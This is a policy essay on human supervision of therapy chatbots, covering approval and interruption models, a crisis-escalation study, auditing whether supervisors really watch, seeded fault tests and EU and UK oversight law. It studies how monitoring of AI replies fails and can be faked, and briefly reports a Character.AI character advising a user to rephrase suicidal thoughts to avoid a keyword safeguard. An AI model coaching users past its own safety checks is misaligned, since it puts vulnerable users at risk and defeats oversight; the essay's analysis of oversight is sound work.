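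Two pilots published in 2026 had people ready to respond. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor a chatbot that assisted with group therapy for students and would be alerted if it produced harmful content, but they received no alerts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Neither result shows whether the software missed anything that should have set off an alert.

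No known trial has randomly assigned users of a therapy chatbot to different levels of human supervision. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* comes closest, but it compared a chatbot with a human therapist.

### Approving, interrupting or reading afterwards

A supervisor who approves each reply before the client sees it always has a chance to stop a harmful one. The peer-support service Koko tried something like this with GPT-3, an early language model. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that the model had drafted replies to about 4,000 people, with human helpers able to edit or reject each draft. Recipients rated these messages more highly than those the helpers wrote alone, and response times halved, to well under a minute. But Koko withdrew the feature because people liked the messages less once they learned that a machine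 had helped to write them. Morris's figures come from a company announcement and don't include how many harmful drafts the helpers stopped.

At Koko, approving a draft was faster than writing the whole message, but it is still slower than letting a chatbot answer instantly. If a therapist needs 30 seconds to read an 80-word draft, check it against the client's last message and release it, the client would wait a total of 15 minutes in a session with 30 replies.

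Approval also gives the supervisor time to act but doesn't make them better at noticing problems. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. These doctors had no patient waiting, and automation bias could well be worse for a therapist who has to approve a fluent reply every minute.

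Interrupting a live exchange avoids the constant delay, but the client may read a harmful reply before the supervisor reacts. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement at a Boston primary care practice. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched each chat through a shared screen on a video call, out of the patient's sight. The physicians had orders to stop the chat in any of four circumstances:

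- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians never stopped a chat. That is reassuring, but even if 3% of such chats needed to be stopped, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 100. The study also excluded patients who came about their mental health. And because nobody deliberately put errors in the AI's replies, the study can't show whether the physicians would have caught a dangerous one.

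In the AMIE study, the physician spoke to the patient on the same call as soon as the chat ended, answered questions and corrected any mistakes. This was useful because errors too small to justify an interruption could be corrected within minutes. A therapist could do the same at the end of a session, while the client is still there to say how she understood the chatbot. This arrangement requires one physician for each patient, who has to stay to the end.

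Staff disrupt a chat least when they read it afterwards, but the delay can be long. Therabot's staff took about an hour, which was soon enough to redirect someone who wanted to treat an infection but would be too late for someone who acted on a harmful reply right away. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that anyone could read every message outside a trial, and suggest that software should pick out risky conversations for people to review.

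Limbic's Unpacked, a telephone therapy for depression already on the US market, combines automatic approval of replies with on-call clinicians. According to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), a blog post by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, the software checks each draft reply before the patient hears it. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time alerts and can take over treatment. This on-call role would probably not count as the active participation that Colorado requires.

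The software avoids the wait for a human, but it makes mistakes. Limbic's check for harmful or non-compliant replies had an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the check would miss about a quarter of the bad replies. Innolitics notes that Unpacked isn't meant for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or eating disorders, so its makers evidently don't rely on the checks alone.

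### Human support is a different thing from safety monitoring

Internet therapy programmes, which teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) through online lessons and exercises, provide the best evidence on what human support does for clients apart from catching errors. In guided programmes, a coach or therapist sends feedback and encouragement, often once a week, while in unguided ones people work through the same kind of material alone.

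Baumeister and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of guidance on Internet-based mental health interventions*, pooled trials that compared guided and unguided programmes. People with guidance had nearly three times the odds of finishing the programme, and their symptoms improved somewhat more. In the few trials that compared supporters with different qualifications, the more qualified supporters did not get significantly better results.

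Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) used records of more than 8,000 participants in trials of internet CBT for depression to examine who benefits from guidance. After treatment, people with guidance scored 0.8 points lower on the same 27-point questionnaire than people without it. By six months, the difference had disappeared. Guidance made little difference to people with mild symptoms. It helped more for people with moderate or severe depression, who are closer to the group that presence rules are meant to protect.

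These trials support human contact but not live presence, because most of the coaches wrote to clients between lessons and never watched them work. A lawmaker who wants clients to stick with treatment could require a weekly message from a person, which takes much less time than sitting through every session.

The benefit of a coach may also be smaller with a chatbot, because a chatbot already answers, remembers and encourages. Therabot's users talked with it on 24 days on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Nobody has yet tested whether a coach would add anything to that.

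Unguided programmes also have a reasonable safety record. In a 2018 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, depression became clearly worse in 5.8% of people who used unguided internet CBT and 9.1% of people in the control groups. But people had written every sentence in those programmes beforehand. A generative chatbot can produce a harmful sentence that nobody has read before, so it may need monitoring even for people who would do well without support.

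### A crisis handover, step by step

The most detailed account of a chatbot calling in a human is *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, October 2026). It tested a crisis procedure for Sona, a generative mental health chatbot, with two groups of US adults recruited online. The second group had at least mild depression or anxiety.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
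| --- | --- | --- |
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who set off an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time until staff tried to contact them | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People staff reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed a suicide risk assessment | 22 | 53 |
| People with current suicidal thoughts at that assessment | 0 | 1 |

**Detection.** In both groups, a questionnaire asked about thoughts of death or self-harm, and any answer other than "not at all" set off an alert. In July, a language model also searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. On a separate set of test conversations, it caught all 58 that experts had labelled as active suicidal thinking and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 harmless ones. But the harmless set left out ambiguous cases, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model handles hints like the one in the invented session. The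 model read each conversation only after it had ended, so someone who mentioned suicide early in a long chat would have had only Sona's response until then.

The system alerted staff by posting a message in their chat channel, and it showed the user a pop-up with crisis numbers and a notice that someone would be in touch. All the alerts arrived. The first clinician to take a case marked it with an eyes emoji so that two people wouldn't call the same user, and the system kept prompting until someone recorded the outcome.

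**A person becomes available.** Half of the first attempts in July came within seven minutes, and the slowest took 58. The researchers could calculate the delay for only 91 of the 284 alerts. Clinicians were on duty around the clock from Monday to Friday, but eight of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived at the weekend.

Sona's staff telephoned people rather than joining the chat, and most people didn't pick up. Adding text messages in July probably helped, although the groups before and after the change also differed in other ways. Many of the people staff never reached kept talking to Sona. In the April group, 48 of these 56 people did, and they had 444 more conversations in total. This is an argument for letting staff join the chat, where the user already is.

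**Emergency help.** The one person with current suicidal thoughts set off an alert at the start of the study, but didn't answer staff's calls, texts or emails. Staff only made contact a month later, when the person set off another alert, replied by text and described concrete plans. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited, and the person denied any intent and did not go to hospital.

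Developers disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking while a human is on the way. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn reports that Therabot flashes a button with links to emergency services and crisis lines, and a staff member calls or texts the user. Therabot keeps talking throughout, even if the user refuses all other help. Jacobson fears that cutting off someone in crisis could have serious consequences. Another chatbot, Clare R, blocks further use when it detects a safety concern, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues.

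When a chatbot blocks certain words, users can learn to hide what they mean. When Hepburn tested Character.AI in June 2025, some words stopped the conversation, and users could continue only if they avoided them. One of its characters advised her to phrase her thoughts differently. A message that expressed suicidal thinking without the forbidden words didn't trigger the safeguard. The pause in California's AB 1988, which lasts until a moderator has reviewed the case, could have had the same effect on users who learned what triggered it.

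### Waiting times and outcomes at crisis text services

People who contact a crisis line by text or web chat sometimes have to wait for a human and never reach one. In 2020, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could answer about 56% of texts and 30% of chats, compared with 85% of calls, according to the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that funds it. Some people whose chats went unanswered probably gave up while waiting, but the figures don't show how many.

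More money and staff shortened waits a great deal. In August 2022, the month after the service switched to the number 988, the average wait across calls, texts and chats was 42 seconds, down from two and a half minutes a year earlier. Such averages normally leave out people who gave up before getting an answer.

Many people who do reach a counsellor feel better. Gould and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys that nearly 40,000 users of the Lifeline's chat service completed before and after talking to a counsellor. Two-thirds of those with suicidal thoughts said the chat had helped, and just under half said they were less suicidal at the end. In a 2022 study of Crisis Text Line, a separate service, almost 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal.

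Neither study had a comparison group, and people who left in frustration were probably less likely to fill in the second survey. The users had also chosen to contact a person, so their reactions may be quite different from those of someone who chose to talk to a machine and then had a person appear.

Crisis counsellors can usually keep people safe without sending the police. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline from people at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in a plan to stay safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A moderator who takes over a companion chat would face the same choice with less training, and might not know where the user is.

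### When a stranger joins a private chat

Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, objected that the human takeover in China's draft rules could add to a user's distress, because the user thinks the conversation is private and another person suddenly joins it at a sensitive moment (summarised in Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). The final rules instead require a call to a guardian or emergency contact, which could be a worse shock than a stranger joining for a teenager who has been hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents.

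No known study has tested a sudden takeover directly. The closest evidence is the fairly encouraging interviews in the Sona study. The people clinicians had contacted were surprised, even some who remembered reading that it might happen, but several found the call reassuring. One said that people "were concerned about me, and that made me feel good". But only seven people gave interviews, and anyone who ignored the calls because they found them intrusive would have been unlikely to volunteer.

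A larger worry is that people will say less if they know a human is reading. In an experiment reported in *It's only a computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person was controlling it.

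People's expectations about what will happen after they disclose something may matter even more. Warner and colleagues (2011) found that US soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as in a routine health check after deployment. Blanchard and Farber (2020) found that 70 per cent of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists did so because they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. If users learn that mentioning suicide brings a call from a clinician or a visit from the police, some will stop mentioning it, and the software will have nothing to detect. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that their advance notice may have had this effect.

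A service can respond to Daum's concern by warning users that a human will read their messages and asking for their consent, so that nobody is surprised. Therabot's users knew that staff would read everything, and they still confided in it about divorces, infections and thoughts of suicide. But people who minded being read would not have joined the trial, and there was no comparison group whose messages went unread, so the trial doesn't show what its users held back.

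A warning can prevent the surprise but still reduce disclosure. Suppose that, of 100 users with suicidal thoughts, 80 would tell a chatbot they believed was private, but only 60 would tell one they knew could call in a human. If staff reached 42% of those 60, as they did in the July Sona group, a person would speak to about 25 of them. But the other 20 would now say nothing, so they wouldn't even get a hotline number. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how much those 25 conversations help and how much disclosure actually drops. Nobody has measured that drop for therapy chatbots.

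How a service gives the warning should make a difference. One of Sona's users wanted a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service, and another suggested telling people how soon to expect a call. Nearly half of the clients in Blanchard and Farber's study said they would be more honest only if something reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalisation. A good notice would therefore explain which situations lead to a call, a welfare check or neither. In a crisis that is not immediately life-threatening, the chatbot could also ask whether the user wants a counsellor to join, and bring one in only if the user agrees.

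Daum's objection has much less force in the kind of session Colorado allows, because the client has met the therapist, knows they are in the conversation and can see when they write. She may still withhold some things she would have told a chatbot alone.

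## Checking that supervision is real

A rule can set a sensible supervision ratio and give the supervisor a clear way to step in, and still fail because the supervisor isn't following the session. Inspectors can't sit in on every session, so they will mostly have to rely on records. Hospitals and insurers have long kept records of human checks, and some of those records listed checks that nobody had really done.

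### Checks that nobody made

On many psychiatric wards, staff must look at each patient every 15 minutes and sign a log. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Inpatient Mental Health Unit Processes* (2026) examined this practice at a US veterans' hospital in West Palm Beach, Florida, where one patient killed another in March 2024. That night, a nursing assistant initialled a check that video showed a colleague making. Another admitted to inspectors that they had recorded a check on the patient who did the killing without looking at that patient.

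The hospital had been auditing these logs since a 2019 inspection that followed a suicide on the same ward, but the audits checked only whether staff had filled in the forms. In 2021 an internal investigation found that four staff members had skipped checks and falsified the records. The investigators recommended watching random samples of video and considering electronic monitoring. The hospital did neither, citing technical obstacles and union rules. In 2025 the nurse manager watched video of two unrelated incidents and saw staff failing to complete their checks both times.

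The hospital accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations and promised regular audits of what staff do. By January 2026 it had bought a system that uses patients' wristbands to confirm that a staff member came close, but had not set a date to start using it.

At another Florida hospital, in April 2025, a technician initialled four checks between 9:15 and 10:00 on a patient nobody had looked at since 9:03. Staff found him dead at 10:18. Video showed missed checks on 18 of the ward's 22 patients. The technician said she had fallen behind while doing other work on the computer. The same could easily happen to a therapist who has a second window open while supervising an AI's conversation. The hospital dismissed the technician and began reviewing at least two consecutive hours of video from one day, one night and one weekend shift each week.

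### Rejections in about a second

US insurers must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PXDX let doctors sign off on rejections without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said (Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). In a 2023 investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

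Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The Hospitalist reported that two members sued in California, alleging that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

Video showed that ward checks were missed, and Cigna's own counts and timings showed how fast its reviews were. An inspector of AI supervision should likewise look for evidence other than the reviewer's signature.

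### Presence, time and agreement

The simplest evidence is a login record, which shows that the therapist's account was open during the session. It can reveal that a therapist was logged in to four sessions at once, or to none, but not who was at the keyboard or whether they were reading. Software could also log whether the chat was the front window and when the therapist last scrolled. Therapists would probably learn to fool such a check, as drivers learned to fool steering-wheel sensors.

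The time a therapist spends on each reply can show that she checked it too quickly, but not that she checked it carefully. At 250 words a minute, an 80-word reply takes about 19 seconds to read. If it was on her screen for two seconds, she can't have read it properly. If it was there for a minute, she may have read it closely or been away from the screen. A minimum viewing time would catch the two-second checks, but it would also encourage therapists to leave replies on screen for longer, whether or not they read them.

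Averages can also mislead, so an inspector needs the individual times. An average of 1.2 seconds could mean that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on every claim, or 0.2 seconds on 49 claims and about 50 seconds on one that looked odd.

Another check is to have an independent clinician read a sample of transcripts without knowing what the supervisor did, and then see how the supervisor responded to the replies the clinician considered harmful. The overall rate of agreement between them is almost useless. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a supervisor who never objects will agree with a perfect clinician 99.9% of the time.

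If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 500 replies will include no harmful ones about 61% of the time. The reviewer should therefore also read conversations that software has flagged or clients have complained about, and report those results separately because these conversations aren't typical. Clinicians often disagree about what is harmful, so a second reviewer should settle doubtful cases.

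### Why a low intervention rate is ambiguous

Very different clinics can record the same number of interventions, although these records look more informative because they show the supervisor doing something. *Human review*, a guide for organisations and auditors from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons.

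| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot replies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful replies | 5 | 100 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 100% | 5% |
| Interventions | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful replies that get past | 0 | 95 |

An intervention log can't show whether supervision is real. A clinic with a good chatbot and an excellent supervisor could record as few interventions as one with a poor chatbot and a supervisor who is barely there. Requiring a minimum number of interventions wouldn't help, because the second supervisor could meet it by interrupting harmless replies.

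Comparing supervisors is more useful if they cover the same chatbot and the clinic assigns their clients at random. If colleagues average five interventions over the same number of sessions, a supervisor who intervenes at the same rate would have less than a 1% chance of recording none. If colleagues average only one, the chance is about 37%, so recording none is very weak evidence that a supervisor isn't paying attention. The comparison also fails if none of the supervisors are paying attention, because their records will look alike.

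The timing of interventions gives some evidence of whether a supervisor is following the conversation. A therapist who corrects a reply 20 seconds after it appears was probably reading along. If all of her corrections come in the last two minutes of each session, she may be skimming the transcript at the end. But none of this shows how many harmful replies there were to catch, so an inspector has to plant some to know the number.

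### Planted threats at airports

Airports test their baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray again without the added picture; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

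*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also more likely to pass these tests, with their odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on the planted images.

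However, the scores overstated the screeners' performance. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the planted images, some of which looked artificial. A therapist who catches 90% of seeded faults may likewise catch a smaller share of real ones.

Comparing screeners fairly also took many images. With about 100 each, some 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. Reaching 80%, the minimum that experts recommend before a score affects someone's job, took 214 images on average. The number of images needed grew as average scores rose above 90%, because such high scores made it hard to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether scores rose because the screeners had improved or because they had come to recognise the images.

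Planted threats should also help counter the rarity effect, but this study only compared scores on two kinds of test, so it doesn't show that the planted images made anyone better at finding real threats.

The US experience suggests that tests should not be left to local staff. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) told the Senate on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no planted-image results in fiscal 2013. Some had turned the function off because it didn't work with new X-ray machines. In 2015, a contractor repeated covert tests at 40 airports where local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff had been running them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and the TSA suspected that screeners had often known when the local tests were coming.

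The TSA then told airports to vary the timing of tests and stop recruiting testers from their own staff, and sent outside teams to run the same tests for comparison. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) found that local and outside results at passenger checkpoints still differed by more than the TSA's standard allowed. A separate inspection team tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because news of a test spreads quickly. A clinic that tests its own therapists could have the same problems.

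### A simulated client in crisis

A clinic can test whether a therapist is supervising a chatbot by having an actor book a session as a new client and follow a script. At a chosen moment, the actor hints at suicide, or the test software replaces the chatbot's reply with a harmful one written in advance. The therapist believes the client is real. The clinic uses an actor because a harmful reply could hurt a real client. Airports don't have this problem when they test screeners by adding a picture of a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.

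The ICO suggests something similar for reviewers of automated decisions. Its list of options includes "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

For a text-only service such as a companion app, software could play the user, as it did in Liao and colleagues' study of chatbots' crisis replies. If the therapist sees the client on video, an actor has to play the client. The test works only with new clients, because a therapist would notice a stranger in a regular client's place. One session also can't test whether a therapist would notice a delusion that grows over two months.

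The scripts should include open threats, hints, harmful reassurance and omissions, because a therapist may be good at noticing one kind of problem and poor at noticing another. Some simulated clients should never be in danger, so that a therapist who interrupts every reply doesn't get a perfect score.

The test must not put real clients at risk. Therapists should know that tests take place, but not when, and should treat every crisis as real until someone tells them otherwise. The tester should reveal the test as soon as the therapist has responded or the time limit has passed, and before anyone calls an ambulance. If a real client needs the therapist during a test, the tester should end it at once.

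When the therapist supervises on call, the same test also checks the alarm. The record should show whether the software raised an alert and how long the therapist took to respond, so the clinic knows whether to fix the alarm or the response time.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a supervisor responds in time to all of 59 seeded faults. If her true detection rate were 95%, the chance of a perfect score would be

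0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

and it would be smaller still if her true rate were lower. An inspector can therefore reject a true rate of 95% or lower at the 5% level, the conventional threshold in statistics. With 58 faults, the figure would be 0.051, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

If a supervisor misses even one of the 59 faults, the test no longer rules out a true detection rate of 95%, because a supervisor with that rate would miss at most one about 20% of the time. The table shows how many tests an inspector needs to reject various rates.

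| True detection rate to reject | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% or lower | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% or lower | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% or lower | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% or lower | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The inspector has to choose in advance how many tests to run and how many misses to allow. Suppose the inspector adds 34 tests, to reach 93, whenever a supervisor misses one of the first 59, and allows only that one miss. A supervisor who catches 95% of tests in the long run then has about a 7.5% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

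Requiring a perfect score would also fail many good supervisors. Someone who catches 99% of faults would still miss at least one of 59 about 45% of the time. If the inspector instead ran 181 tests and allowed up to four misses, this supervisor would pass about 96% of the time, and the inspector could still rule out the same 95% rate. This test is fairer, but it takes about three times as many sessions.

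Few clinics could run 59 tests for each therapist, since at one a week they would take more than a year. A clinic could instead test its therapists as a group, but the group can do well even if one member is weak. If ten therapists share 59 tests, each gets about six. A therapist who never reads the chat would fail nearly all six, but one who catches 80% would still have about a one in four chance of passing them all.

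These calculations are valid only if the seeded faults are as hard to notice as real ones and occur throughout the working day. If every test is an explicit suicide threat at ten in the morning, a supervisor could catch them all and still miss a kindly worded harmful reply at the end of a long shift.

The test measures whether the supervisor notices and reacts in time, but not whether the reaction works, which is the last part of the catch rate. A supervisor who responds to 95% of harmful replies, and whose response helps 80% of the time, prevents 76% of the harm. An actor can report that the therapist sounded calm and asked the right questions, but not whether a suicidal person would have been safer afterwards. A clinic would have to follow up with real clients to learn that.

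### A specimen record

A presence rule could require a clinic to keep a short record of each session and publish or file its test results once a year. The entries below are invented. The last column summarises the closest duties in the EU AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Record | Specimen entry | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor and workload | Named therapist and licence number; present 14:00 to 14:50; no other session open | A competent person must oversee the system; no supervision ratio |
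| What the supervisor saw | Reply 31 on the therapist's screen at 14:22:07, chat in the front window | System logs kept for at least six months; no record of the supervisor's attention |
| Interventions | 14:22:31, therapist corrects reply 31 and asks about suicidal thoughts; reason: reply endorsed a harmful belief | The overseer must be able to override or stop the system |
| Independent review | 20 random sessions this quarter, plus every session with an alert; 3 harmful replies found, 2 corrected at the time | Not required |
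| Seeded tests | 93 by an outside tester this year; 1 missed; slowest response 70 seconds | Not required |

The log can list each reply by number, so an inspector can check the supervisor's work without reading what the client wrote. Names and times alone aren't enough. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says the evidence should include the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, who takes over if the problem is serious, and what happened when the system went wrong.

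The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's article on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. Article 14 goes further than Colorado's act in requiring the means to intervene. But a provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without anyone measuring whether supervisors catch mistakes.

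The article requires a specific human check in only one case. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight is still difficult to define and that testing for it will be complex. Seeded tests would give regulators one definition they could check, at least for the parts of oversight that involve noticing a problem and reacting to it.

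The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign a competent overseer and keep logs. These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

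UK data protection law treats a decision as automated unless a human was meaningfully involved. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ICO's draft guidance requires the person to review the decision while it can still be changed, have the power to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant facts. A "token gesture" doesn't count. In an ICO example, a hiring manager who rejects a candidate with one click because of a low automated score has not been meaningfully involved. Cigna's batches of 50 would probably fail this test too.

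Colorado's act doesn't require any of the records in the specimen, so a licensing board would have to rely on the therapist's notes, the client's memory and any records the chatbot's vendor had kept.

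## What the requirement costs and what could replace it

Even a clinic that can prove its therapists take part in every session has to pay for their time. Under Colorado's rule, a fifty-minute session with a chatbot takes fifty minutes of a therapist's day, the same as a session without a chatbot. Software can save time on notes and billing, but the act allows that without a therapist present, and a clinic can get those savings without letting a chatbot talk to clients. Because using a chatbot in sessions won't lower the cost of therapy, a clinic would have to believe that it makes therapy better. For clinics that mainly want to see more people, the rule may have much the same effect as Illinois's ban.

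### Too few therapists to go round

Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports that advocates of chatbot therapy argue it can fill gaps left by a shortage of providers. In August 2024, the US Health Resources and Services Administration counted 122 million people, more than a third of the population, in areas short of mental health professionals. Up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to behavioural care, according to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which cites the figure in support of the state AI pilots it runs.

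If each of those 500,000 people had one fifty-minute chatbot session a month, with a therapist taking part throughout, the sessions would require 5 million therapist hours a year. A therapist who sees clients for 25 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, provides 1,150 hours, so Utah, which already has a shortage of therapists, would need about 4,300 more.

### People who use a chatbot anyway

Colorado's rule binds therapists, so anyone can still use general-purpose chatbots and exempt self-help tools. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that people increasingly turn to chatbots for mental health advice. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which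 would be about 5.4 million people nationally. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22%.

The rule therefore makes supervised chatbots expensive, while unsupervised ones stay cheap or free. Some clients who would have used a chatbot with a therapist may use one alone instead. But few clinics offered supervised chatbot sessions before the law, and most of the young people in that survey were probably never choosing between the two, so this shift could be small at first and grow as the supervised products improve.

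Colorado's rule had been in force for less than four months by early December 2026, so any measurement of its effect would be preliminary. Illinois, whose ban dates from August 2025, offers a longer record. Rising chatbot use in either state would not by itself show displacement, because use is rising elsewhere too. A researcher would need to follow people who were in therapy or looking for it, and compare them with similar people in a state without such a law. Asking what they used the chatbot for would also help, since a client who uses one to practise an exercise between sessions has not left therapy. For now, displacement is a plausible risk that has not been established.

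### Who takes the blame

The rule can also be unfair to the therapist. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) developed the idea from accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Public discussion afterwards focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them out of practice. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern, since the courts held the operator criminally responsible but not Uber.

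The idea is close to that of a "liability sponge", but Elish emphasizes who benefits. A vendor whose chatbot endorses a client's despair can blame the licensed therapist who was present. The therapist did not train the model, may never have seen its test results, and saw the reply at the same moment as the client. A licensing board can discipline the therapist but has no authority over the vendor.

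But a therapist who takes part in a single session has more control than those pilots had. The therapist can usually decline to use the product, and can correct a reply seconds after it appears. The comparison is much stronger for a therapist with ten chat windows open in software their employer requires.

### Rules that make a bad tool respectable

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argues that the policies still legitimise faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then face less pressure to show that the tool should be used at all.

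In therapy, the worry is that a clinic could adopt an untested chatbot and defend it by saying a therapist is always present. Colorado's presence clause doesn't require evidence that the chatbot works. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the same assumption in government, that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

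Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. Under the same rule, before letting clients use a chatbot, a clinic would have to test whether therapists catch its mistakes.

Green's evidence is mostly about officials who review scores and recommendations, often with little time for each. A therapist in conversation with one client should do better, because they are taking part rather than only watching. That weakens the first step of Green's argument, but not the second. If a therapist catches half of the harmful replies, the clinic can still advertise a supervised service, and clients have no way to find out about the replies the therapist missed.

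### What defenders of presence can answer

One reply is that having a human present makes it clear who is responsible. Jaiswal and colleagues argued this in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, writing about Doctronic, an AI service that has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January. When a physician wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can turn to a named, licensed clinician, a board and a malpractice insurer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises their account of the alternative, in which responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician who checked earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who clicked "accept". The human present may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, but that is a weak reason to leave an injured patient with nobody to complain to.

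Utah's approach suggests that requiring a physician's name is not enough on its own. Every prescription in its pilots carries a licensed physician's name, either because that physician approved it or because physicians set the protocol that the AI follows, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Once the state relaxes the review, a physician may therefore be responsible for a prescription they never saw. This closely matches Elish's crumple zone, although the company must also carry malpractice insurance or insure itself.

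Defenders also want to keep untested products away from patients. When Illinois banned AI therapy, the head of its licensing department, Mario Treto Jr., said people deserved care from qualified professionals, not from programs that assemble answers from the internet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it began. In April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and argued that medical professionals must review every such pilot before it starts. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that a physician approved every renewal in the first phase, and promised to involve the board more. The board and the division have since set up a working group.

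The board demanded expert scrutiny before launch, which a presence rule doesn't provide. Having a human present can limit the harm an untested product does to each client, and the added expense may keep the product off the market, but the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for testing it.

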